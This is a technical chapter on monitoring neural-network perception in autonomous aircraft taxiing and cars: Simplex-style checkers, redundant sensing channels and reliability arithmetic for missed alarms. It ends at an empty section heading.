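A fallback that only brakes leaves the aircraft stopped on the runway with no trustworthy measurement of its position. A second perception channel can provide that measurement, using either a different sensor, such as a satellite receiver, or a simpler program that processes the same images. The second channel also serves as a monitor, because large errors in the network's output make the two channels disagree.

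In the one-variable runway example, the network reports z = y + e, where y is the true offset and e the perception error. Let the second channel report w = y + b, where b is its own error. Subtracting one from the other gives

z − w = e − b

Subtracting one report from the other cancels the unknown offset. Suppose b is never more than 0.5 m in either direction, and the monitor raises an alarm when the reports differ by more than 2 m. When there is no alarm, e is at most 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 m, the largest error the controller can tolerate. The constant 4 m error, which passes every check for smooth motion, produces a difference of at least 3.5 m and raises the alarm at the first report. The runway seam, which an activation monitor accepts, also raises the alarm because it produces a difference of at least 2.5 m.

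The argument depends entirely on the bound for b. If the same cause shifts both channels' estimates 4 m too far to the right, the difference is zero and the monitor does not raise an alarm.

Few second channels are accurate to half a metre all the time. Most drop out, drift or provide only narrower information, such as whether anything is in the way.

### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

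Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft systems, built a design of this kind with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes it. While a neural network guides the steering from camera images, three monitors estimate the aircraft's offset by other means:

- The GPS monitor adds up the velocities from a satellite receiver. It is the preferred source.
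- The computer-vision monitor looks for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and its estimate resets the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The system uses it only when both are unavailable.

The resets are necessary because small errors accumulate. A steady velocity error of 2 cm per second causes a position error of 1.2 m after a minute. A steady acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² causes a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute, so the inertial monitor can only bridge short gaps.

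A selector continually picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager turns that monitor's estimate into one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The command depends on the aircraft's current offset and on where it would stop if it braked. Slowing to half speed cuts the 5.7 m braking distance in the earlier example to 1.4 m. Slowing also gives the network's estimate time to improve and the monitors' confidence time to rise, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

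These commands respond to the aircraft's position, not to disagreement between the network and the monitors. A harmless perception error therefore causes no alarm, but the system reacts to a harmful one only after the error has begun to move the aircraft.

To produce unsafe behaviour, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

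A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, as activation monitors and other novelty detectors usually do. It could not trigger an intervention and was used only to decide whether the aircraft could recover from a temporary slow or halt command. This is a sensible use for a monitor that often misses unfamiliar images, because if it wrongly accepts one and the aircraft resumes taxiing too early, the position monitors can still stop it again.

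The proofs cover the decision logic. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. According to Cofer, it also modelled the architecture and verified it with AGREE, a tool that checks whether the components' assumptions and guarantees fit together. Collins Aerospace describes the network's fault as a simulated defect on Deep Taxi, an autonomy platform that Boeing developed. Cofer's slides show individual runs with and without the monitors, but give no rates for missed alarms or unnecessary stops.

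The proofs cannot correct a wrong offset, and the monitors are less independent than they look. The GPS monitor needs the runway's heading to distinguish sideways motion from forward motion. If the heading in the runway database is wrong by one degree, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s appears to drift sideways at 5 × sin 1° ≈ 0.09 m/s, or about 5 m in a minute.

The resets can also spread an error. Suppose that in low sun the edge detector, like the network, mistakes the runway seam for the painted line. If the vision monitor then resets the GPS monitor, the GPS estimate is also 3 m off, and so is the inertial estimate if it starts from either the vision or the GPS estimate. All the channels now agree on the wrong position, even though sunlight doesn't affect satellite signals. A designer could have the system reject any reset that moves the estimate by more than the GPS monitor could plausibly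 have drifted.

Cofer raises the more general question of whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a painted line. In a later talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), which includes a similar design for avoiding other aircraft, perception is still the hardest task to verify.

### Checking that an obstacle exists without naming it

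For cars, the most dangerous perception error is often missing an obstacle altogether. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal collisions with public investigation reports. In three of them, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring that anyone was there.

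Their design therefore checks only whether obstacles exist. Staying out of the areas O₁, O₂, … occupied by separate obstacles is the same as staying out of their union, O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ …. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know which ground is occupied and how far away it is, but not what occupies it. Underestimating the distance delays the car, but overestimating it is dangerous, so the design needs a strict bound on overestimates.

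The checker is a geometric program called Depth Clustering. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The beams come from a vertical stack of lasers that rotates on the roof. In each direction, the program starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope between each point and the next one up. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and nearly vertical on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks the point as part of an obstacle.

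The gaps between beams widen with distance, so a low object may fit between two of them. Bansal and colleagues derive the minimum height at which detection is certain and enclose it under a straight line:

y ≥ ax + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. The result holds when every beam that hits something solid returns a measurable echo, at least one beam hits the ground in front of the obstacle, and the obstacle is wide enough for a beam to strike it. At 75 m, the required width is less than 18 cm.

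From the detection distance, the braking deceleration A and the computing delay L, they calculate a speed below which the car can always stop:

v = √((AL)² + 2AD) − AL

D is the detection distance minus a safety margin. For a stationary car whose back is 0.75 m high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These values imply that D is only about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. The delay is optimistic, since the slowest measured times for the detector and the fault check add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s.

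While the car drives, the checker compares the obstacles it detects with those the learned system detects. If the learned system has missed an obstacle and a collision is possible, the car brakes. If the learned system has detected the obstacle, the checker leaves the decision to it, even when that leads to a collision, because the checker cannot determine whether avoiding the obstacle would be more dangerous. For example, hitting a deer may be safer than swerving into traffic.

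Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The scenes contained 7,565 records of obstacles that posed a collision risk and met the distance condition. The detector passed an automatic check on 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes. They counted no missed obstacles. Many of the records show the same vehicle in successive frames, so they amount to far fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

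They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle at various distances and speeds. In a third of them, they deleted the obstacle from the learned system's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the start. Above that speed, there were more collisions than with immediate braking.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a car that pulls out from the side. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The complete program then filters out noise and groups the points, and nobody has proved that these later steps never discard a real obstacle.

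### Letting the checker use the network's lanes

The checker in Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this unnecessary braking by letting information flow in both directions.

In one approach, the checker sends the learned system the constraint its plan violates and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. Like the classic design, this is safe because the car carries out only checked actions.

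Letting the checker use the network's output is more contentious, since certification standards normally keep unverified outputs out of the safety software. The checker uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond to an obstacle the network missed. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in an adjacent lane, and ignores it if it is farther away.

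Whether this preserves the guarantee depends on how information flows through the system. In the paper's graph of the software, arrows show which functions depend on which. The checker may use a function if no path of arrows connects that function to the obstacle detector in either direction, but not if the function feeds the detector, because one fault could then corrupt both the detector and the checker.

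In the main experiment, a driving network called TransFuser++ drove in the CARLA simulator, in clear daylight and without traffic. The researchers simulated a missed obstacle by replaying the network's commands from an empty road. Each system had ten runs with an obstacle in its lane and ten with one beside it:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Completed, obstacle in lane | Completed, obstacle beside lane | Time, completed runs |
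|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

No system collided with the obstacle beside the lane. TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from outside, so the researchers tested replanning separately in the nuPlan simulator, where the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested the two directions together, and ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, so the case for safety depends on the proof.

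The proof assumes that no sensor fails, that obstacles are stationary, and that the lane estimate is correct whenever the guarantee is to apply. The last assumption does not weaken the formal guarantee, which never covered lane errors, but relying on it can make the car less safe in practice. Suppose the network misses a stopped car and also places the lane boundary a metre too far to one side, so that the stopped car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, whereas the new design releases the throttle and may hit the stopped car. Bansal and colleagues argue that the assumption does not reduce safety because a car that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway, but by their own risk bounds the new design is somewhat riskier when both functions fail.

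Such a double failure can have a single cause. The network computes lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare on a wet road can hide the lane markings and the stopped car in the same image, even though no arrow in the graph connects the two functions. If a shared processing stage fed both functions, its faults could reach the checker through the lane estimate, which the paper forbids. The theorem assumes correct lanes, so it does not cover such double failures, but they can still happen on the road.

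### NASA's centreline monitor

In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, NASA researchers He and Schumann (2024) built a monitor for the taxiing problem that draws on many weak sources. Once a second, it receives the network's outputs, the local time, the wheel speed, data from the navigation system, and measures of the camera image such as brightness and blur. A program called R2U2 checks these against rules in temporal logic. One rule forbids the aircraft from being near the right edge and pointing further right for more than ten seconds.

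Some of the limits come from simulated taxi runs in which the researchers looked for conditions that made the system fail. The network was trained only on images taken at 9:00, and its success rate dropped after 14:00, when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera. A rule therefore restricts operation to between 9:00 and 14:30, which still includes half an hour in which performance has begun to fall.

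A clock is an unusually independent monitor because glare and dirt don't affect it. But it is only a proxy for the sun's position. On a runway with a different heading, or in a different season, the shadow would fall across the image at a different time.

The monitor has much less independent information about the offset. The navigation system supplies the starting position and the speed along the runway, and He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified. One rule compares the network's first report with the starting position, so it could catch a 4 m error present from the beginning. The other offset rules use the network's own reports, so an error that develops later satisfies them if the wrong reports form a smooth, plausible series.

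When a rule fails, the system may switch to a second neural network before it uses a conventional fallback. The first network is more accurate overall, but dirt on certain parts of the lens disrupts it badly. The second is less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when it detects an obstruction in one of those places. This helps with a speck of dirt, but both networks use the same camera, so neither has a usable image if the lens fogs over completely. An earlier paper, *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022), allows for redundant sensors as inputs to the monitor, and for fallbacks that range from dead reckoning to stopping and contacting a remote operator.

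He and Schumann ran their study in a flight simulator and did not report rates of missed or false alarms. Their study is most useful for its list of physical conditions under which the network fails.

Comparisons within a single image share even more sources of error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to check whether satellite signals are consistent with each other, and applies it to features that a network detects in a camera image. One misplaced feature will usually disagree with the rest. But if a knock to the mount turns the camera two degrees to the left, all the features shift together, just as they would if the aircraft had a different heading. The features still agree, but the estimated heading is wrong by two degrees. A conventional vision program with the same calibration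 file would make the same error.

### Vision-language models as a second opinion

A vision-language model is trained on large collections of images and text, so it can evaluate an image in terms of everyday concepts such as a runway or a pedestrian. It could therefore check a perception network without hand-written definitions of those concepts.

Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a monitor for an experimental NASA rover that has to follow a path to a traffic cone. A model called CLIP compares each image with captions for "on the path" and "cone encountered", and the monitor counts a caption as true if the similarity is above 0.4. It then checks the order of events against a formal rule. The researchers present this as a research idea and acknowledge that such models still handle complex spatial relationships poorly. Taxiing an aircraft requires that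 kind of spatial judgement, because "on the runway" is true both at the centreline and half a metre from the edge.

The models also make perception errors. *BetterCheck* (2025) examined descriptions of traffic scenes by GPT-4o and MiniCPM-V, and warns about models that overlook or invent objects. An overlooked object can cause the car not to brake, while an invented one makes it drive too defensively. *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) observed inconsistent outputs from such systems and concludes that methods for reducing hallucinations are not enough to make the systems trustworthy.

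One response is to calibrate the model against known outcomes. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a model the front-camera image with the car's planned path drawn on it. The monitor outputs "safe", "unsafe" or both, and aims to omit "unsafe" for at most a chosen fraction α of the plans that would end in a collision. As with other conformal methods, this limit holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data, and the model can assess only what the front camera shows.

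Speed is another limit. *BetterCheck* found the models of 2025 too demanding to run in a car and too slow to reach over a network. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a study of autonomous ships, reports that a system using a cloud model gives about one answer every one to two seconds. Its anomaly detector found every hazard in a small test with edited images and raised false alarms on about 4% of normal images. Two seconds may be acceptable on a ship, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 10 m in that time, and in the runway example the fallback sometimes has to take over within one second. At one image per second, a 4% false alarm rate would also mean a false alarm every 25 seconds on average.

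*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* deals with the delay by querying the large models in advance or at a low rate. The models suggest places to retreat to and describe likely dangers, and faster software uses the stored answers once a separate monitor raises an alarm. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) go further and keep these models out of direct control. They treat the models as assistants whose outputs need independent checks, and place them above a Simplex layer with a verified controller.

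A vision-language model is a strange choice of independent channel compared with a geometric lidar program. It is trained on different data from the perception network, so it may well recognise a scene that was not in the network's training data. But it usually receives the same image as the network, and it has no stated detection limits from which to calculate a safe speed.

### Fog in front of the camera and the lidar

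Fog can make a camera and a lidar fail at the same time. Water droplets scatter light before it reaches the camera, so distant objects lose contrast and merge with the background. The droplets also scatter the lidar's laser pulses on the way out and back, so the echo from a solid object may be too weak to detect.

The first condition for Perception Simplex, that every beam returns a measurable echo, then fails. The paper's rule of thumb is that lidar range falls tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog. This rule accounts only for absorption and scattering in the air. Echoes also weaken because the light spreads out, even in clear weather, so the rule probably overstates the loss.

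Suppose a car is driving at 17 m/s, just under its clear-weather limit, when it enters fog that reduces the lidar's range from 100 m to 10 m. A stationary car is blocking the lane. The camera network and the lidar program both report an empty road, and because the two channels agree, there is no alarm.

At 10 m the lidar program detects the obstacle and the car brakes. At 7.5 m/s², it needs more than 19 m to stop from 17 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at

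√(17² − 2 × 7.5 × 9.83) = 11.9 m/s

or 43 km/h. (The missing 0.17 m is the distance covered during the computing delay.) The checker, the switch and the brakes have all worked as designed.

The speed formula does allow for fog. With a range of 10 m and the same margin, it gives a limit of 12.1 m/s, and a car that had already slowed to that speed would have stopped in time. But the system can apply that limit only if it has an accurate estimate of its lidar's current range. Bansal and colleagues leave the accurate calculation of that range to other work, and a lack of echoes is ambiguous because an empty road also returns few echoes. The car needs a separate measurement of visibility, or a rule that keeps it off the road when fog is forecast.

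Fog barely weakens GPS signals, so the GPS monitor in the Collins design would still work on a foggy runway. It could keep a taxiing aircraft near the centreline, but it could not detect another aircraft parked there.

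## How missed alarms void the safety guarantee

In the fog example, the car hit an obstacle although its safety theorem was correct. The theorem did not apply because fog had violated one of its conditions. The runway proof is also conditional. If the perception error never exceeds ε, the aircraft stays within its limit. After a single larger error, the proof no longer applies, so an accident is possible but not certain.

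An alarm hands the aircraft to the fallback, which has its own proof. After a missed alarm, neither that proof nor the verified controller's applies. Ruchkin and colleagues call the guarantees "void" in this case and add that they are very hard to re-establish during operation, because verification takes too much computing. The problem is older than neural perception. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that engineers cannot confirm assumptions about a component's environment until that environment is fixed, so a proof made before deployment does not rule out errors afterwards.

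A missed alarm cannot be distinguished on board from normal operation, because the monitor raises no alarm in either case. An engineer can state in advance only how often the proofs will fail to apply.

### Adding up the ways to fail

Harm requires at least one of the four claims in the safety argument to fail. Let λ be the number of times per hour that the perception error leaves its bound, counting each continuous episode as one failure. The monitor stays silent in a share m of these failures and raises the alarm too late in a share l. The fallback takes over h times per hour, and each takeover fails with probability f. Finally, the aircraft departs from the equations of motion w times per hour, for example by skidding. Then

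harm per hour ≤ λm + λl + hf + w

If none of these events happens, the proofs apply and the aircraft stays safe, so every accident involves at least one of them. The sum counts an accident twice if two of them coincide, which only raises the bound. The bound therefore holds even if the events are related, for instance because rain both blinds the network and lengthens the braking distance.

The takeover rate h includes false alarms. Even a fallback that fails once in a million takeovers would fail about once every 2,800 hours if there were 360 false alarms an hour and control returned to the network after each.

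### A target of one in a billion

If the perception error leaves its bound once per 1,000 hours and the monitor catches 95% of these failures, the first term is

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 per hour

or 5 unguarded failures in 100,000 hours. Not every one of them ends in an accident, but no proof covers any of them.

The usual target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is a rate of one in a billion per hour. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives this figure from a fleet's lifetime flying hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, and none of these 100 kinds of failure should occur in the fleet's lifetime, each kind can have a rate of at most about one in a billion per hour.

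With one perception failure per 1,000 hours, the monitor may then miss only one failure in a million, and even that leaves nothing for the other three terms. To show such a miss rate with 95% confidence, an engineer needs n independent failures, all caught, where

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≈ 3 million. A single miss raises n to about 4.7 million. If the failures had to occur naturally, they would take 3 billion hours, or 10,000 years for the fleet of 100 aircraft.

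Simulation produces failures faster, but the result is valid only if the simulated failures occur in the same proportions as real ones and the test reliably recognises a miss. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000. A monitor with that miss rate would still miss one failure in 10 million hours, a hundred times the target rate. More typical evidence, such as a hundred caught failures, is compatible with a miss rate of 3%.

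If the network fails less often, the monitor can miss a larger share of its failures. If the error exceeded its bound only once in a million hours, a miss rate of one in a thousand would be enough, and the engineer could show it by having the monitor catch 3,000 failures without a miss. But the engineer would also have to show that the error exceeds its bound that rarely, which takes about 3 million hours without a failure.

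### From frames to journeys

Developers usually report error rates per image. At 10 images per second, a camera takes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one every 100 hours would require a monitor that wrongly rejects only one image in 3.6 million.

That conversion gives only an average. If the alarms come in bursts, most journeys may have none. The same applies to perception errors. A ten-minute taxi run produces 6,000 images. If one image in 6,000 is bad and the bad images are scattered at random, 63% of runs contain at least one. At the same error rate, if they come in one-minute bursts of 600 because low sun blinds the camera for that long, only one run in 600 is affected. A lone bad image may do no damage, but a minute of them probably takes the aircraft off the runway.

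Miss rates are even harder to convert. Take a monitor that misses 5% of bad images, and a fallback that has to take over within one second, or ten images. The chance of getting no alarm in that time depends on which images the monitor misses:

| How the misses are distributed | No alarm in the first second |
|---|---|
| Independently from image to image | One failure in 10 trillion |
| In 5% of failures, the monitor misses every image | 5% of failures |
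| Every failure lasts a minute, and the monitor misses the first three seconds | All failures |

All three monitors have the same miss rate per image. For the harm bound, the engineer has to count failures and check whether the alarm for each one came before the deadline.

### Measuring misses on failures

The miss rate m must also be the share of *failures* that the monitor misses. If perception fails on one image in 10,000, a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct on 99.99% of images, but its miss rate is 100%.

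The runway-detection study by Dario and colleagues shows how different the two kinds of figures can look. The wrong outputs that the box monitor accepted made up only 16.2% of all test images, but 80% of the network's errors. The study also tested artificially degraded images, where the share of errors caught varied widely. These are the results at the strongest setting of each effect:

| Images | Network wrong | Errors the box monitor caught |
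|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% |
| Fog | 29% | 27% |
| Frosted blur | 41% | 20% |
| Excess brightness | 61% | 34% |
| Out of focus | 62% | 21% |
| Noise | 82% | 6% |

The monitor's miss rate therefore depends on what causes the failures. If noise caused most failures in service and excess brightness caused most failures in testing, the true miss rate in service would be 94%, but testing would have measured 66%.

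The harm bound concerns only errors that the controller cannot tolerate. A slightly misplaced runway rectangle counts as wrong when perception is tested on its own but may be harmless to the aircraft. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* therefore recommends evaluating a monitor within the complete system, by running the same scenarios with and without it.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

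Two monitors that each miss one failure in 1,000 seem to miss one in a million together. This is true only if they miss failures independently. Let 1% of failures happen in dense fog, where each monitor misses 10%, and let both monitors catch everything else. Each then has an overall miss rate of 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Even if chance alone decides which failures each misses in the fog, the probability that both miss is

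0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This is a hundred times the product of the two monitors' overall miss rates. If both monitors always miss the same failures, the joint miss rate is one in 1,000, the same as with one monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula from earlier work on software reliability. The probability that both channels fail is

p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average failure probabilities, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the failure probabilities in a particular situation. The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the fog example it is 0.000099, and the product contributes only 0.000001. Engineers rarely know the covariance, and separate tests of the two channels cannot reveal it.

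The three monitors in the runway-detection study missed errors almost independently. Separately they missed 77%, 80% and 80% of the errors, so if they were independent they would together miss 49%, and they actually missed 52%. But these monitors miss most errors, so a small group of shared misses hardly changes the combined rate. At a miss rate of one in a million, the same small group would account for most of the misses.

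Developers can test for dependence between detection channels. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes a freight train with two channels that use different cameras, processor boards and power supplies. The developers use a chi-squared test to check whether the two channels' errors are associated. If the errors are associated, they retrain the neural network on different data or change its structure. Otherwise, they multiply the channels' miss rates.

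A passed test is weak evidence when misses are rare. In the fog example, 1,000 test failures would produce an average of 0.001 joint misses if the monitors were independent, and 0.1 with their actual dependence. In either case, the test data would contain no joint miss at least nine times out of ten.

Shared logic can also defeat a second channel. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, a fault in the main fuel computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both main computers had failed. They suggest that the designers added this rule to avoid false alarms.

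### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying the probabilities is safe in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

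They call such a channel "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be one that will never fail, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails when needed, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is *not* perfect. The proof then takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
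3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. It says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular occasion.

The probability of failure is therefore at most p_A × p_B. This bound has no covariance term because p_B is the probability that B has a design fault. Fog can make both channels more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether B has such a fault.

The assessors' *beliefs* about the two numbers may still be linked. If A fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the requirements, B's designers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby cover this with a term C for causes common to both channels:

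failure probability ≤ C + p_A × p_B

Their example uses 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, so C + p_A × p_B is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels tenfold would reduce p_A × p_B to 10⁻⁷, but C would keep the total slightly above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors recommend against claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* avoids the need for C with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, continues this work with a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

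For a monitored system, the bound on undetected failures per hour is M + λ × p_B, where M covers mechanisms the monitor shares with the system, such as sensors, and p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If λ is 0.001 per hour and p_B is 0.001, their product is one in a million per hour. Perception monitors rarely qualify for this bound, so it probably can't be used to justify such a low rate in the runway example.

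A monitor can be perfect only with respect to the condition it checks. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working exactly as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

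Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between a monitored condition and the event it stands for varies from one occasion to the next, so an engineer has to measure it as a reliability and cannot include it in the probability of perfection. In the runway example, a program may evaluate the monitored condition Q perfectly, but the proof also requires Q to imply the perception assumption A. A box monitor with flawless software could still miss 80% of the errors. Only the formula with the covariance applies to such a monitor.

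The argument suits the switch and the braking fallback better, since both can be simple and have exact specifications. It could also suit the lidar checker of Bansal and colleagues, at least within its stated conditions. M would then have to include the chance of being outside those conditions, for instance in fog.

*Certified Control* (2021) argues that a simple perception monitor for cars cannot easily be verifiable, intervene only when necessary, and notice every real danger all at once. In falling snow, a simple lidar monitor either brakes for snowflakes or filters them out along with some real obstacles. An algorithm that can distinguish snow from obstacles is difficult to verify. According to the paper, imperfect monitors are still useful, but they are not sufficient to ensure safety.

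### Monitors lose value as the network improves

A monitor's measured miss rate applies only to the version of the network it was measured on. For example, a network might have 100 failures, of which the monitor catches 80. If further training removes 70 of those 80, 30 failures remain and the monitor catches only 10 of them. Its miss rate has risen from 20% to 67%, even though the monitor itself is unchanged.

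Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove a car from camera images, and the monitor, a conventional lidar program, braked if it detected an imminent collision. They saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They first recorded the runs without the monitor, then replayed them and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

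The table compares the second and fifth versions in ordinary traffic and with twice as many vehicles:

| | Version 2, ordinary | Version 5, ordinary | Version 2, more vehicles | Version 5, more vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 76% | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version crashed less often than the second without the monitor but more often with it. This happened in all four traffic conditions tested. In the condition with more vehicles, the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor and 18% more with it. The later training must therefore have removed some crashes but added others that the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who combined the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor with the second version's coverage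 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km over the four conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The monitor also supervised the network's driving rather than checking a separate position estimate. But the effect on the harm bound would be the same, because λ and m can change together. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system after every change to the network. At a target miss rate of one in a million, each reassessment would mean catching another 3 million failures.

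Their monitor also raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps per second, that is 144 to 360 false alarms an hour. The replay method did not account for any accidents that unnecessary braking might have caused.

### The guarded taxiing system

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated how an imperfect monitor affects Boeing's TaxiNet over a whole taxi run. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, obtained by counting how often the network output each position and heading for each true one. For example, when the aircraft pointed straight ahead, the network classified it as pointing left in 30% of the images. They combined this table with a coarse model of the aircraft with five strips of taxiway, three ranges of heading and three steering commands. They then used a program called PRISM to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the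 taxiway or turns too far.

Their monitor, or guard, works in the opposite way to a box monitor. It contains rules describing the neuron activations that accompany *wrong* outputs, learned from a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule matched 755 of these images, and the network's error exceeded 1 metre or 5 degrees on all of them. If an image matches a rule, the system rejects it and takes another picture. After a set number of rejections in a row, it aborts the run.

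The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images. The network reported the wrong heading range for 3,333 images, and the guard missed 2,190 of these errors, about two thirds. It still lowered the computed probabilities of both kinds of accident.

The published model shows why a weak guard can help. An aircraft that starts on the centreline can leave the taxiway after just three commands, almost always through the same series of mistakes. Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives:

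| Mistake | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right on the centreline | 26.6% | 23.7% |
| Continues instead of turning back | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| Continues again | 17.2% | 11.1% |
| All three in a row | 0.91% | 0.39% |

The guard reduces each probability moderately, but the reductions multiply, so the risk falls by 57%. The absolute figures mean little for a real aircraft because the model is so coarse.

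This gain depends on the model treating successive readings as independent. If a shadow caused the first mistake and stayed in view, it could cause the other two as well. In the extreme case where the first mistake makes the others certain, the risk is 26.6% without the guard and 23.7% with it, a reduction of only 11%.

Assuming independence also makes aborts look rare. The guard rejects 17.9% of images, so ten independent rejections in a row have a probability of about one in 30 million. Ten in a row are far more likely if the cause of the first rejection stays in front of the camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future work. They also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited number of test images, but the method could handle only the first few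 steps within two hours of computing time.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), a later paper, builds separate probability tables for bright and dark scenes. TaxiNet had a low probability of error in constant bright light, and the analysis showed how strongly safety depended on the lighting. A single table built from all the images would have hidden this dependence.

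Pooling can also make the risk look smaller than it is. If a network makes a dangerous mistake on 1% of readings in bright light and 21% in the dark, the average over equal numbers of bright and dark runs is 11%. Three mistakes in a row then seem to have a probability of 0.11³, or 0.13%. The true figure is the average of 0.01³ and 0.21³, which is 0.46%.

Peper and colleagues build a probabilistic model of perception from recorded runs and prove a safety bound for it. After this verification, they also test whether the bound is still valid for data from the setting where the system will operate. This test can reveal a change in conditions before deployment, but not one that happens afterwards.

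### What survives a missed alarm

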